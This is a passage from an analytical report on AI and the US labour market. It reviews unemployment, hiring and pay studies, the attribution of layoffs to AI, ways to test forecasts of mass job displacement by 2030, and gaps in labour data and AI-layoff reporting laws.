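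The main reason, though, is that fewer people are in the labour force. In a town where 6,000 people have jobs and 250 are looking for one, unemployment is 4.0 per cent. Suppose 100 workers retire during the year, and employers fill 70 of their posts with job seekers and abolish the other 30. The town has lost 30 jobs, but only 180 people are still looking for work, so unemployment has fallen to 2.9 per cent.

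The national labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed. Labour force growth was already slowing in December 2025, when WBHM gave two causes: baby boomers are retiring quickly, and the Trump administration has restricted immigration. If the labour force keeps shrinking by 1 million a year, employment can fall by about 80,000 a month without raising the unemployment rate above 4.0 per cent.

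Some people may have left the labour force because they could not find work. If participation had stayed at 62.5 per cent and the same share of adults had jobs, unemployment would now be 5.1 per cent. Ageing would have lowered participation anyway, so discouraged workers can account for only part of the difference between 5.1 per cent and the actual rate of 4.0 per cent.

Economists disagree about which explanation matters more. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that firms cannot add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and pointed to how few industries were hiring. Pay data support Long's view, because a shortage of workers should push wages up. Instead, pay growth has slowed, and an average hour's pay buys about 0.7 per cent less than a year ago. Even if Long is right,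 the labour market is far from the one Amodei described. Unemployment of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million people looking for work, 10 million more than now.

### Few layoffs and few new hires

Employers are dismissing unusually few people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they laid off 1.6 million workers in September, 1 per cent of payrolls. In early November an average of 195,000 people a week filed new claims for unemployment benefit, the lowest four-week average on record. But firms hired only 5.4 million people in September, 3.4 per cent of payrolls, so people without jobs have fewer openings to apply for. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) reports one sign of improvement, that job postings on the website Indeed had risen above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years.

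Goldman Sachs economists expect this combination to last one more year before AI displacement has a larger effect. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 14 million people. He argues that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover.

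The political writer Richard Hanania offers a reason for such delays. Managers may keep people whose reports AI could write because they like having a team, want someone to share the blame, or feel bad about dismissing anyone. If so, they would let those people go in a recession, and the low layoff rate would be weak evidence that AI cannot replace these workers.

A weakness of Goldman's argument is that good employment figures before a recession cannot be evidence against it. When a recession comes, people will be tempted to blame AI for every lost job. The Triple Revolution committee made that mistake with computers in 1964, just before unemployment fell.

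### Comparing occupations

Heavy job losses in a few occupations might not show up in national totals if other occupations were growing, so researchers check whether the jobs most exposed to AI have done worse than the rest.

The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked AI's effect on jobs since October 2025. Its researchers wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They measured how far the share of workers in each occupation had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and found a broadly stable labour market. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 similarly found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that changes in the mix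 of occupations had followed AI's arrival.

This test can detect only large effects. The Burning Glass Institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is about 1 per cent of American employment. Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, the mix of occupations would have changed by about one percentage point in three and a half years, which ordinary movement between occupations could easily hide. The Yale results are strong evidence that AI has not yet removed one job in ten, but they don't rule out smaller losses.

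In March, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) made a more direct comparison for Anthropic in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They began by measuring each occupation's observed exposure to AI. A task counts if a language model could at least halve the time it takes and people use Claude for it at work often enough. It counts in full if Claude does the task alone and half if Claude helps a person. AI could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but their observed exposure was only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75 per cent, while 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Real exposure is higher because the measure leaves out work that people do with other companies' models.

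Massenkoff and McCrory then used the government's monthly household survey, which records the previous job of each unemployed person, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with workers who had zero exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could miss up to about 400,000 additional unemployed workers in a group of roughly 40 million. It would have detected a white-collar recession on the scale of 2007–09, which they expect would double the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 per cent.

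Unemployment rates by previous occupation also leave out people who have never had a job, such as a graduate who fails to find a first job in an exposed field like finance. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. Throughout the period, about 2 per cent a month started work in the least exposed occupations. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

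The first version of their chart had the two groups' labels swapped. Anthropic corrected it three days after publication, TechInformed reports.

The 14 per cent fall agrees with the payroll study of young workers, although Massenkoff and McCrory used a different source and a different measure of exposure. They warn that the people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

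European Central Bank economists found a much larger difference between American occupations. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026) sorted occupations by the risk that AI would replace their workers and compared their employment growth from 2019 to 2025. Employment fell by more than 4 per cent in high-risk jobs and rose by 13 per cent in low-risk jobs, according to Tech.co's *AI Boom Hasn’t Altered Labor Force or Wages*. With other influences held equal, the gap was about 15 percentage points, Allwork.Space reports. Moder and Pommer still describe the effect on total employment as muted, because growth in low-risk jobs more than offset the losses.

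Their period begins three years before ChatGPT's release. It includes the pandemic, which moved many people between industries, and clerical employment was already falling before then. This probably explains why the Yale researchers, who start counting in November 2022, find so little change. The 15-point gap is therefore better evidence that jobs vulnerable to AI were already in decline than that generative AI caused the decline.

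### Firms that use AI, and evidence from abroad

Ramp compared its spending records with employment data from Revelio Labs and found that employment grew by 10 per cent at firms that adopted AI. This is evidence against the idea that firms usually buy AI to cut staff, but it does not show that AI creates jobs.

Firms that adopt AI may grow faster for other reasons, such as new funding. For example, one software firm with 20 employees might raise $20 million in January, subscribe to an AI coding tool in March and have 30 employees by December, while another firm of the same size raises nothing, buys nothing and still has 20. In a simple comparison, the ten extra jobs would look like an effect of the tool, even though the investors paid for them. Matching firms that had grown at the same rate beforehand would not fix this, because the money arrived at about the same time as the software. A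 researcher would need some firms to adopt AI for a reason unrelated to their prospects, for example because the supplier launched in their state first.

The same problem affects the Census Bureau's finding that heavier users of AI were more likely to report job cuts. In both cases, a firm's existing sales expectations probably influenced its decision to buy AI.

Danish data allow a better test, because government registers record each person's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to the registers. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, so that the results depended less on each worker's own ambition. Their estimates rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than about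 1 per cent. Users of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 saved only about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, which left employers little scope to raise pay or cut jobs.

There is less evidence for the euro area as a whole. Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, told the European Parliament in February that AI was raising productivity without causing mass redundancies (Cygnus, 2026, *ECB’s Lagarde says AI is boosting productivity*). Her statement is an informed judgement, not a measurement of AI's effect. Most euro-area countries also make dismissals harder than the United States does, so AI's first effects there would probably appear in hiring.

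### Is AI holding down pay?

Firms could also take the gains from AI by paying people less than they otherwise would, without cutting jobs. In July the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a study that claims to have found this. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimates that real pay in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen 6.7 per cent behind since 2023, with no detectable effect on employment.

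The study tracked 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 in Anthropic's data on the use of Claude. Its difference-in-differences method accounts for lasting pay gaps between occupations, such as programmers earning more than cooks, and for anything that raised or lowered all pay in a particular year. The estimated loss in pay was $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

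The study's main weakness is how few highly exposed occupations it has. Only 11 of the 321 met the standard, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Edlich and Slok still divide workers by earnings and industry. They find a shortfall of 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, but no significant shortfall for top earners. Some of these figures must therefore depend on a handful of occupations.

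Pay data for single occupations also fluctuate a great deal. The table shows changes in real pay between 2022 and 2024, as reported in IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), which covers the same study.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Change in real pay, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −1.5% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | −2.7% |
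| Software testers | 0.52 | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −5.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | More than a third of tasks | +8.4% |
| Administrative law judges | About 0.3 | +17.5% |
| Radio announcers and DJs | Relatively low | −52% |

The typical radio announcer's pay is unlikely to have fallen by 52 per cent in two years. The figure suggests that estimates for small occupations can jump for reasons unrelated to actual pay. A similar error in one of the 11 exposed occupations could noticeably change the 6.7 per cent figure.

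Economists quoted in the Chinese report raise further objections. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute notes that cheaper software leaves firms with money to spend on other things, which may raise other people's pay. If programmers' pay stayed the same while everyone else's rose by 3 per cent for this reason, Edlich and Slok's method would record a 3 per cent loss for programmers, although nobody had become poorer. Technology firms also paid unusually well when they were over-hiring after the pandemic, and some of the shortfall may reflect the end of that boom. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. But he expects it eventually to reduce American wages more than employment, because people with weak unemployment benefits have to take whatever work they can get.

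Other researchers have found the reverse of Apollo's pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms had adjusted mainly through employment and hardly at all through pay, and the ECB (2026) reports that the gap in job growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations did not produce a gap in wages. The studies measure exposure differently, so they don't cover quite the same workers. But these two used more occupations or more detailed records than Apollo did, so for now Apollo's 6.7 per cent figure is a hypothesis worth testing on better data.

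Apollo has an interest in the subject, since it invests clients' money in companies that gain if pay rises more slowly than output. But Torsten Slok's record makes deliberate bias less likely. 财富FORTUNE's *最新研究：AI并没抢走饭碗，但偷走了工资* (2026) reports that he wrote in April that AI was everywhere except in the economic statistics, and published a post on 29 May saying there was no evidence that AI was causing unemployment. Two months later he reported a result that fits poorly with his earlier optimism.

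The same article cites a Software Finder survey of 1,005 American workers, in which those who resisted AI earned $65,645 a year on average and those who used it eagerly earned $81,526. The gap doesn't show that using AI protects pay, because managers and other well-paid people are more likely to use it.

There is firmer evidence that workers in general are being paid less in real terms and receiving a smaller share of output. Real wages and salaries were 0.4 per cent lower in June than a year earlier, according to the government's employment cost index, which isn't distorted when hiring shifts towards low-paid industries. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in the non-farm business sector received 52.8 per cent of its output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Both declines are consistent with the fourth of the five claims, that most people's income from work will fall. But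 workers' share of output has been falling for decades, and higher inflation explains much of the recent loss in real pay. Nobody has yet shown how much of either decline was caused by AI.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons that American employers give for job cuts. AllMind's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* reports the firm's figures for the first nine months of 2025. Employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI, 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to the federal government's cost-cutting drive.

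American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, or more than 14 million in nine months, so the cuts attributed to AI were about one in 800 layoffs. The true share could be higher, because Challenger counts only announced cuts and many firms dismiss a few people at a time without announcing it. The share has probably also grown since 2025, as firms have used AI more.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. A chief executive who attributes job cuts to AI sounds more competent than one who admits to hiring too many people or losing customers. Critics call such exaggeration "AI washing". Employers also have reasons to play down AI's part, because naming it can frighten the remaining staff and attract politicians who want to tax or restrict it. The news digest Briefly reports that Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing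 heavily in AI, and that the company said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether AI had taken over any of the work.

A company that honestly attributes layoffs to AI can mean several things. It may have given the work to an AI system, which is displacement in the ordinary sense. It may have dismissed people because it expects AI to be able to do their work next year, in which case it may have to hire some of them back. Or it may have cut staff to pay for data centres and AI subscriptions. In that case AI is the reason for the layoffs but doesn't take over the work, and the company may do less of it.

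A claim that AI caused layoffs is more believable if the company keeps up its output without the lost staff, if the same jobs do not reappear at a contractor or in a cheaper country, and if AI was already in use for the tasks those workers did. Few companies publish enough to check any of these. The Census Bureau's survey of employers is more reliable because the answers are confidential, so firms cannot use them to impress investors. In that survey, about as many firms said AI had increased their employment as said it had reduced it. Neither company announcements nor the survey is likely to capture vacancies that firms leave unfilled, which may be the most common way for jobs to disappear while hiring is this weak.

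## What evidence would confirm or refute the forecasts

An observation can test a forecast only if a rival forecast predicts something different. The American unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent in November 2026 does not test these forecasts against each other. People who expect AI to spread slowly would have predicted it, and so would people who expect new jobs to replace the lost ones. It is also consistent with Amodei's forecast, because he gave AI until May 2030 to raise the rate. Better tests use measurements for which these forecasts already predict different values, or soon will.

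### A test for each claim

The thresholds in this table are judgements, set high enough that an ordinary year should not cross them.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Where to look | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do the work | Agents complete over half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects without help | The share, 15.8% in mid-2026, is still under a third at the end of 2028 | Remote Labor Index; METR's time horizons | With each new model |
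| 2. Firms use it in place of people | Observed use in computer occupations climbs from 33% of tasks towards the 94% AI could speed up, mostly with AI working alone | Use levels off, or grows mainly as help for workers | AI companies' usage data; Census survey of employers | 2027 |
| 2. Jobs disappear | Employment keeps falling in the most automated occupations while their output holds up | Employment there keeps pace with similar occupations | Payroll records (monthly); government survey of occupations (yearly) | 2027–28 |
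| 3. The displaced find no work | Office workers' monthly chance of leaving unemployment halves, and many search for over a year | They find work about as fast as in the 2010s | Household survey (monthly) | Within a year of large job losses |
| 3. The work they find is worse | Three years on, they earn at least a fifth less than similar people who kept their jobs | They earn within 5% of them | Employers' wage records; survey of displaced workers (every other January) | Three to four years after the losses |
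| 4. Most people's income from work falls | The labour share falls so fast that median real pay drops while output grows | Median real pay rises, even if the labour share falls | Pay and labour share data (quarterly) | 2028–30 |
| 5. The loss lasts | People displaced in the late 2020s, and those who start work after them, are still behind ten years later | The gap closes, or later entrants do as well as earlier ones | Wage records | Late 2030s |
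| 5. People without assets stay without them | Few households that own nothing have acquired anything ten years later | As many acquire assets as do today | Surveys that follow the same families | Late 2030s; the 2050s for their children |

Success on the Remote Labor Index would be stronger evidence for the forecasts than failure would be against them, because AI could do badly on the index's animation and audio projects and still handle most of the work in an insurance office.

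The job-finding rate deserves more attention because a collapse in it should be visible well before unemployment looks alarming. If it fell from the roughly 22 per cent a month that Korinek and colleagues take as normal to about 8 per cent, unemployment would take about eight months to get halfway from 4 to 10 per cent.

In the test of the fourth claim, the median should include working-age adults who earn nothing, so that job losses among the low-paid cannot raise it. A fall in the labour share is not enough by itself, because a drop from 60 to 50 per cent would shrink total pay only if output had grown by less than 20 per cent.

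### Where the predictions differ now

People with the three views of AI and jobs agree about today's unemployment rate but disagree about how AI use should be developing. The "alarmed" expect use to grow fast and shift from helping workers to replacing them. The "patient" expect it to grow slowly and stay shallow, however well AI scores on tests. The "excited" also expect fast growth, but with rising sales and hiring in the occupations that use AI most. Measures of AI use can therefore test the patient view against the other two in the next year or two, and employment in the most automated occupations can test the alarmed view against the excited one.

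The three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027, so the researchers write that today "none of the three can be ruled out". Employment data would be calm in 2026 under all three. But the share of the economy's work that AI does has to grow at very different speeds to reach the three end points. The table simplifies the model's S-shaped curves to steady growth from 1.4 per cent.

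| AI's share of all work | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| End of 2028 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Time to double | 28 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |

By the end of 2027, AI's share of work would have grown by about half in the modest scenario and nearly quadrupled in the extreme one. A good measure of that share would show which path the economy was on before the unemployment rate revealed much. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

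Nobody measures the share well yet. The estimate of 1.4 per cent combines Claude usage data from late 2025 with a rounded figure for how widely firms use AI, and Korinek and colleagues call it conservative. An error of one percentage point would be enough to mistake the modest scenario for the substantial one, or the reverse, at the end of 2027. The Census survey gives a rough check. At the pace of the year to October 2026, the share of employers using AI doubles about every 21 months, which is between the modest and substantial rates. But the survey figure does not show how much each firm uses AI.

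The split between automation and augmentation also helps test the forecasts. About half of Claude's use in its chat application looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through other companies' software. The modest scenario assumes that AI will do half of its work alone in 2030, and the extreme scenario assumes 90 per cent. If business use grows much faster than chat, the average will move towards 90 per cent even if nobody changes how they chat.

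### How far calm data should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet labour market counts against the forecasts. Let p be the probability someone gives to mass displacement by 2030, a the chance of seeing calm data if mass displacement is coming, and b the chance of seeing them if it is not. After calm data, the new probability is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

To use illustrative numbers, a person might start with a 30 per cent estimate that mass displacement is coming. They think calm data in late 2026 had a 60 per cent chance if it is coming, since some early signs should have appeared by then, and a 90 per cent chance if it is not. Seeing calm data would lower their estimate to 0.18 ÷ 0.81, or 22 per cent, a modest change.

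If the data are still calm at the end of 2028, that will be much stronger evidence against mass displacement. Only a year and a half of the original five years would remain, so the person might now put the chance of calm data at 10 per cent if mass displacement is coming and 85 per cent if it is not. Their 22 per cent probability of mass displacement would then fall to about 3 per cent. If the data are not calm by then, it would rise to about 63 per cent under the same assumptions. The data from 2027 and 2028 can therefore change a reasonable person's mind in either direction, unlike the 2026 data.

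Reasonable people can choose different inputs. Someone who accepts the scenarios, which diverge late, might put the chance of calm in 2026 at 85 per cent even if mass displacement is coming. A calm 2026 would then lower their probability of mass displacement only from 30 per cent to 29. Someone who believes that firms will automate nothing for years and then many steps at once, as the O-ring model allows, might on the same assumption put the chance of calm at the end of 2028 at 50 per cent. Calm would then lower the 22 per cent to 14 instead of 3. That position is coherent, but the more confident someone is that the data will stay calm until the last moment, the less any earlier data can support them.

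### What the statistics can detect

Existing surveys would reveal the white-collar recession that Massenkoff and McCrory use as a benchmark, in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs doubles from 3 to 6 per cent. About 1.2 million more people would be out of work, but the national rate would rise only from 4.0 to about 4.75 per cent, which could be put down to ordinary economic weakness. Comparing unemployment among more and less exposed workers is a much more sensitive test, but it would probably still miss a rise of less than about one point in the exposed group.

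Unemployment is harder to measure in a single occupation. Suppose a monthly survey includes 150 paralegals, and 3 per cent of all paralegals are unemployed. On average it will find four or five of them out of work, but the number will usually vary by chance between one and nine. Nine would be 6 per cent, so researchers cannot tell from one month's survey whether unemployment has doubled. They can pool a year of surveys to reduce the noise, but then they learn about a sudden change up to a year late. Beech (2026) also reports in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the share of households answering the main survey has declined over the past decade.

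Administrative records avoid sampling error because they count everybody who files. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts the state's new unemployment claims each month by how exposed the person's last job was to AI. In October, about 49,800 claims came from highly exposed occupations, 1.3 per cent fewer than the month before and within the usual fluctuation. Up to May 2026, the researchers found no statewide surge since ChatGPT's release, but claims had risen and stayed high among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. If AI starts to displace people in large numbers, claims should rise in groups like these before the state total rises.

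The tracker also misses graduates who have never had a job and most self-employed people, because they cannot claim unemployment benefits. It does not count workers who quickly find a worse job either. It would miss a collapse in hiring almost entirely, and most of the evidence of harm so far is in hiring.

### How a recession could look like AI, and a shrinking workforce could hide it

Rising unemployment in occupations exposed to AI may have a cause other than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 groups of occupations. The risk is normally 20 to 80 per cent lower in exposed occupations than in others. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, shortly before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and months before ChatGPT's release.

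When the researchers compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release without accounting for interest rates, AI exposure appeared to have a large and highly significant effect, which a careful analyst would have taken as evidence that AI was destroying jobs. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the effect of exposure after the release was no longer significant and added almost no explanatory power.

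The records behind this result end in October 2025, and they cover people who have lost jobs, so they largely miss young people who were never hired. Frank and colleagues also found a few states, including California and Washington, where unemployment risk in computer occupations did rise after ChatGPT's release. The next recession will distort comparisons between more and less exposed workers in the same way, on a larger scale. Ordinary recessions hit builders and factory workers hardest, which would make exposed office workers look safe by comparison. A slump that began in technology and finance would have the opposite effect. If disappointed investors stopped funding AI, the software engineers who lost their jobs would be among the most exposed workers in the country, and a comparison by exposure would wrongly attribute their job losses to AI doing their work.

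Output data helps to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by weak demand. If AI is replacing workers, firms produce as much as before with fewer of them. Suppose employment falls by 3 per cent in a year. If output grows by 3 per cent, output per worker has risen by about 6 per cent, which is far above normal and hard to explain without new technology. If output also falls by 3 per cent, output per worker has not changed, and weak demand is the likely cause. This test would fail in a spiral like Citrini's, where displaced workers spend so much less that output falls too. Better evidence would then come later, from whether firms hired people back for the same jobs once demand recovered.

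A shrinking workforce can keep job losses from raising the unemployment rate. If the labour force keeps shrinking as it did in the past year, employers could cut roughly 80,000 jobs a month without raising unemployment, or about 3.4 million over the 42 months to May 2030. That is most of the nearly 4 million white-collar jobs lost in the substantial scenario.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would show more of the job loss than the unemployment rate. Anthropic (2026) proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, with preparation starting at about 5 per cent and emergency measures at about 10 per cent, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It says governments should also watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. If officials acted only on the unemployment rate, help could come too late for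 people who had stopped looking for work.

### Fixing the 2030 deadline

A forecast can't be proven wrong if its deadline is always a few years away. If we count each version of Amodei's forecast from the date he made it, the deadline has moved back by 18 months over an 18-month period.

Moving the deadline back each year also hides what the forecaster should have learned. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to mass displacement within five years, spread evenly at 14 points a year. If three years pass without it, 28 points remain for the last two years and 30 for its not happening in the period. The chance of its happening by the original deadline is then 28 out of 58, or 48 per cent. After a fourth year without it, the chance is 32 per cent. A forecaster who repeats "70 per cent within five years" every year has either found new reasons for confidence each time or ignored the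 years that passed without mass displacement. It is fair to judge each version by its own deadline, so that a later forecast does not cancel an earlier one.

Amodei gave his original forecast on 28 May 2025, so it should be judged against the figures for May 2030. No official statistic measures entry-level white-collar jobs, so a substitute has to be chosen now, before anyone knows which choice would favour their side.

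| Part of the forecast | Count it as fulfilled if, by May 2030, |
|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent | the unemployment rate has averaged at least 10% over three months, or the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job is 5 points lower than in May 2025 |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | the share of people aged 22 to 27 working in management, professional, sales and office jobs, averaged over a year, is half what it was in the year to May 2025 |
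| AI is the cause | unemployment has risen more among people whose last job was white-collar than among others, and a panel chosen in advance finds no better explanation |

The first row includes an alternative because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. About 83 per cent of this age group are in the labour force, so a 6-point rise in the unemployment rate would lower the share with a job by about 5 points. The second row uses age in place of seniority, so it misses a 40-year-old who starts again as a junior accountant. The third row needs a panel because a technology slump could also meet the numerical test.

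Amodei's forecast could be partly right. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear but unemployment stays at 5 per cent, he was right about AI and firms but wrong about what happens to the people. If unemployment reaches 10 per cent because of a financial crisis that hits every trade, he was wrong, even though the rate would match his forecast. At the pace in ADP's payroll data, employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would fall by about 15 per cent in five years. It would have to fall more than four times as fast to halve by 2030.

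No outcome can strictly refute a forecast that AI "could" cause mass job loss, but a forecast that gives a probability can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If mass displacement does not happen, someone who said 30 per cent scores 0.09 and someone who said 70 per cent scores 0.49. One result is weak evidence of anybody's skill, so it helps to ask many questions that will be settled soon. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a proposal in Congress to give the National Science Foundation $6 million over five years for prizes that reward accurate short-term forecasts about AI and work.

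### Why permanence takes longest to test

Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labour stays much lower. The two look the same at first. Suppose two groups of workers each lose 25 per cent of their pay, and the loss halves every two years in one group but stays at 25 per cent in the other. After a year the losses are 18 and 25 per cent, close enough to be confused in a small survey. The difference is clear after four years, when the losses are 6 and 25 per cent. For people displaced in 2028, researchers could not make that four-year comparison until 2032.

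A loss that lasts for one generation of workers may not create a permanent underclass, as the case of AT&T's telephone operators shows. To show that an underclass was permanent, researchers would need to follow people who start work in the 2030s, and eventually their children. They would also need to survey the same families' wealth over time. If a quarter of Americans own nothing in 2028 and a quarter own nothing in 2038, they may be the same people, or most of the first group may have bought homes while others fell behind.

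Some partial signs would come sooner. One is whether hiring of beginners recovers after the next recession, as it usually has. Another is how people who start work in 2028 or 2029 fare compared with those who started in 2024, which would show whether students had adapted. A growing number of people out of work for more than two years would be a bad sign even if total unemployment were steady. The early evidence on ownership is political. The federal government has begun to open investment accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic wants Congress to extend them to working adults, starting with those most exposed to AI. If legislators spread ownership while wages still give voters some leverage, a permanent underclass becomes less likely, though small accounts would change little.

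None of this can refute the strongest version of the forecast, in which machines eventually do all work and wages collapse, because it has no date and would be consistent with a 2030s without mass job loss. Evidence could count against it only gradually, for example if robots remain poor at physical work for decades or if people keep paying for human services when better machines are available.

### The missing data

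The United States collects a lot of data about work but cannot connect it. The wage records Beech describes follow individual workers from one employer to the next, with a delay of four to six months, but do not include occupations. The monthly survey of job openings and hiring covers about 16,000 workplaces and also omits occupations. Surveys of AI use mostly ask firms yes-or-no questions, and nobody links the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether claims clerks at insurers that bought AI did worse than claims clerks at insurers that did not. A growing number of states have begun to add job titles to their wage records, which would help fill the gap in occupation data.

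Job advertisements are available daily, but a 2024 analysis cited by Beech found that 18 to 22 per cent of online ones were for positions the firm never intended to fill. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* points out that statistics on new kinds of work are also weak. This biases the debate towards pessimism, because a lost job in an old occupation appears in the figures at once, while a job in a new one may have no category for years.

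The most popular proposal is to make employers report job cuts caused by AI, but experience so far is discouraging. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York added a question about AI to its mandatory layoff notices in 2025, and that no employer has cited AI in the year since. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts announced across the country in the first eleven months of 2026 that employers attributed to AI. That was 21 per cent of all the cuts it recorded, and up from 54,694 a year earlier. The two records cover different areas and different kinds of layoff, but it is hard to believe that New York had none. Companies seem more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labour department. The 142,393 cuts are still less than 1 per cent of the roughly 17 million layoffs in those months.

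Other states are trying anyway. Connecticut's rule took effect in October, and California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. The California law doesn't change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small cuts will go unreported. According to a California Assembly committee, an earlier draft would also have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, which seems to be how most exposed jobs are disappearing. A later version instead calls for a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028, according to the legislature's digest, published by CalMatters.

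Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. MeriTalk reports that it would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many positions they had left unfilled, and how many people they had hired or retrained. It has not become law. New York's legislature has passed its own version, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report once a year, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August the New York bill's sponsor was still urging the governor to sign it.

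GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and this doubt applies to all of these schemes. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that in February the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its staff and cited AI, while critics pointed to the company's own problems. A form would have recorded Block's explanation without showing who was right. It would be better to ask employers for things they can count, such as how many people do each job, how many vacancies they have closed, how much work they complete and which tasks they have given to AI. Researchers could then estimate the cause by comparing firms, and employers would find it harder to choose a flattering explanation.

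AI companies hold the rest of the evidence. Anthropic supports requiring AI laboratories, including itself, to report how customers use their systems, and concedes that one company's data is incomplete. Reports from every large developer would show whether businesses were handing whole tasks to AI, and in which occupations, months before any effect on jobs appeared in employment surveys.

In 2027 the Bureau of Labor Statistics will begin a new National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which interviews the same people repeatedly over decades. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants it to include questions about AI from the start. These young people will enter work during the years the forecasts cover, and the survey could show in the 2040s whether those who lost out early ever caught up. If the first interviews leave out AI, researchers will have to rely on what people remember.
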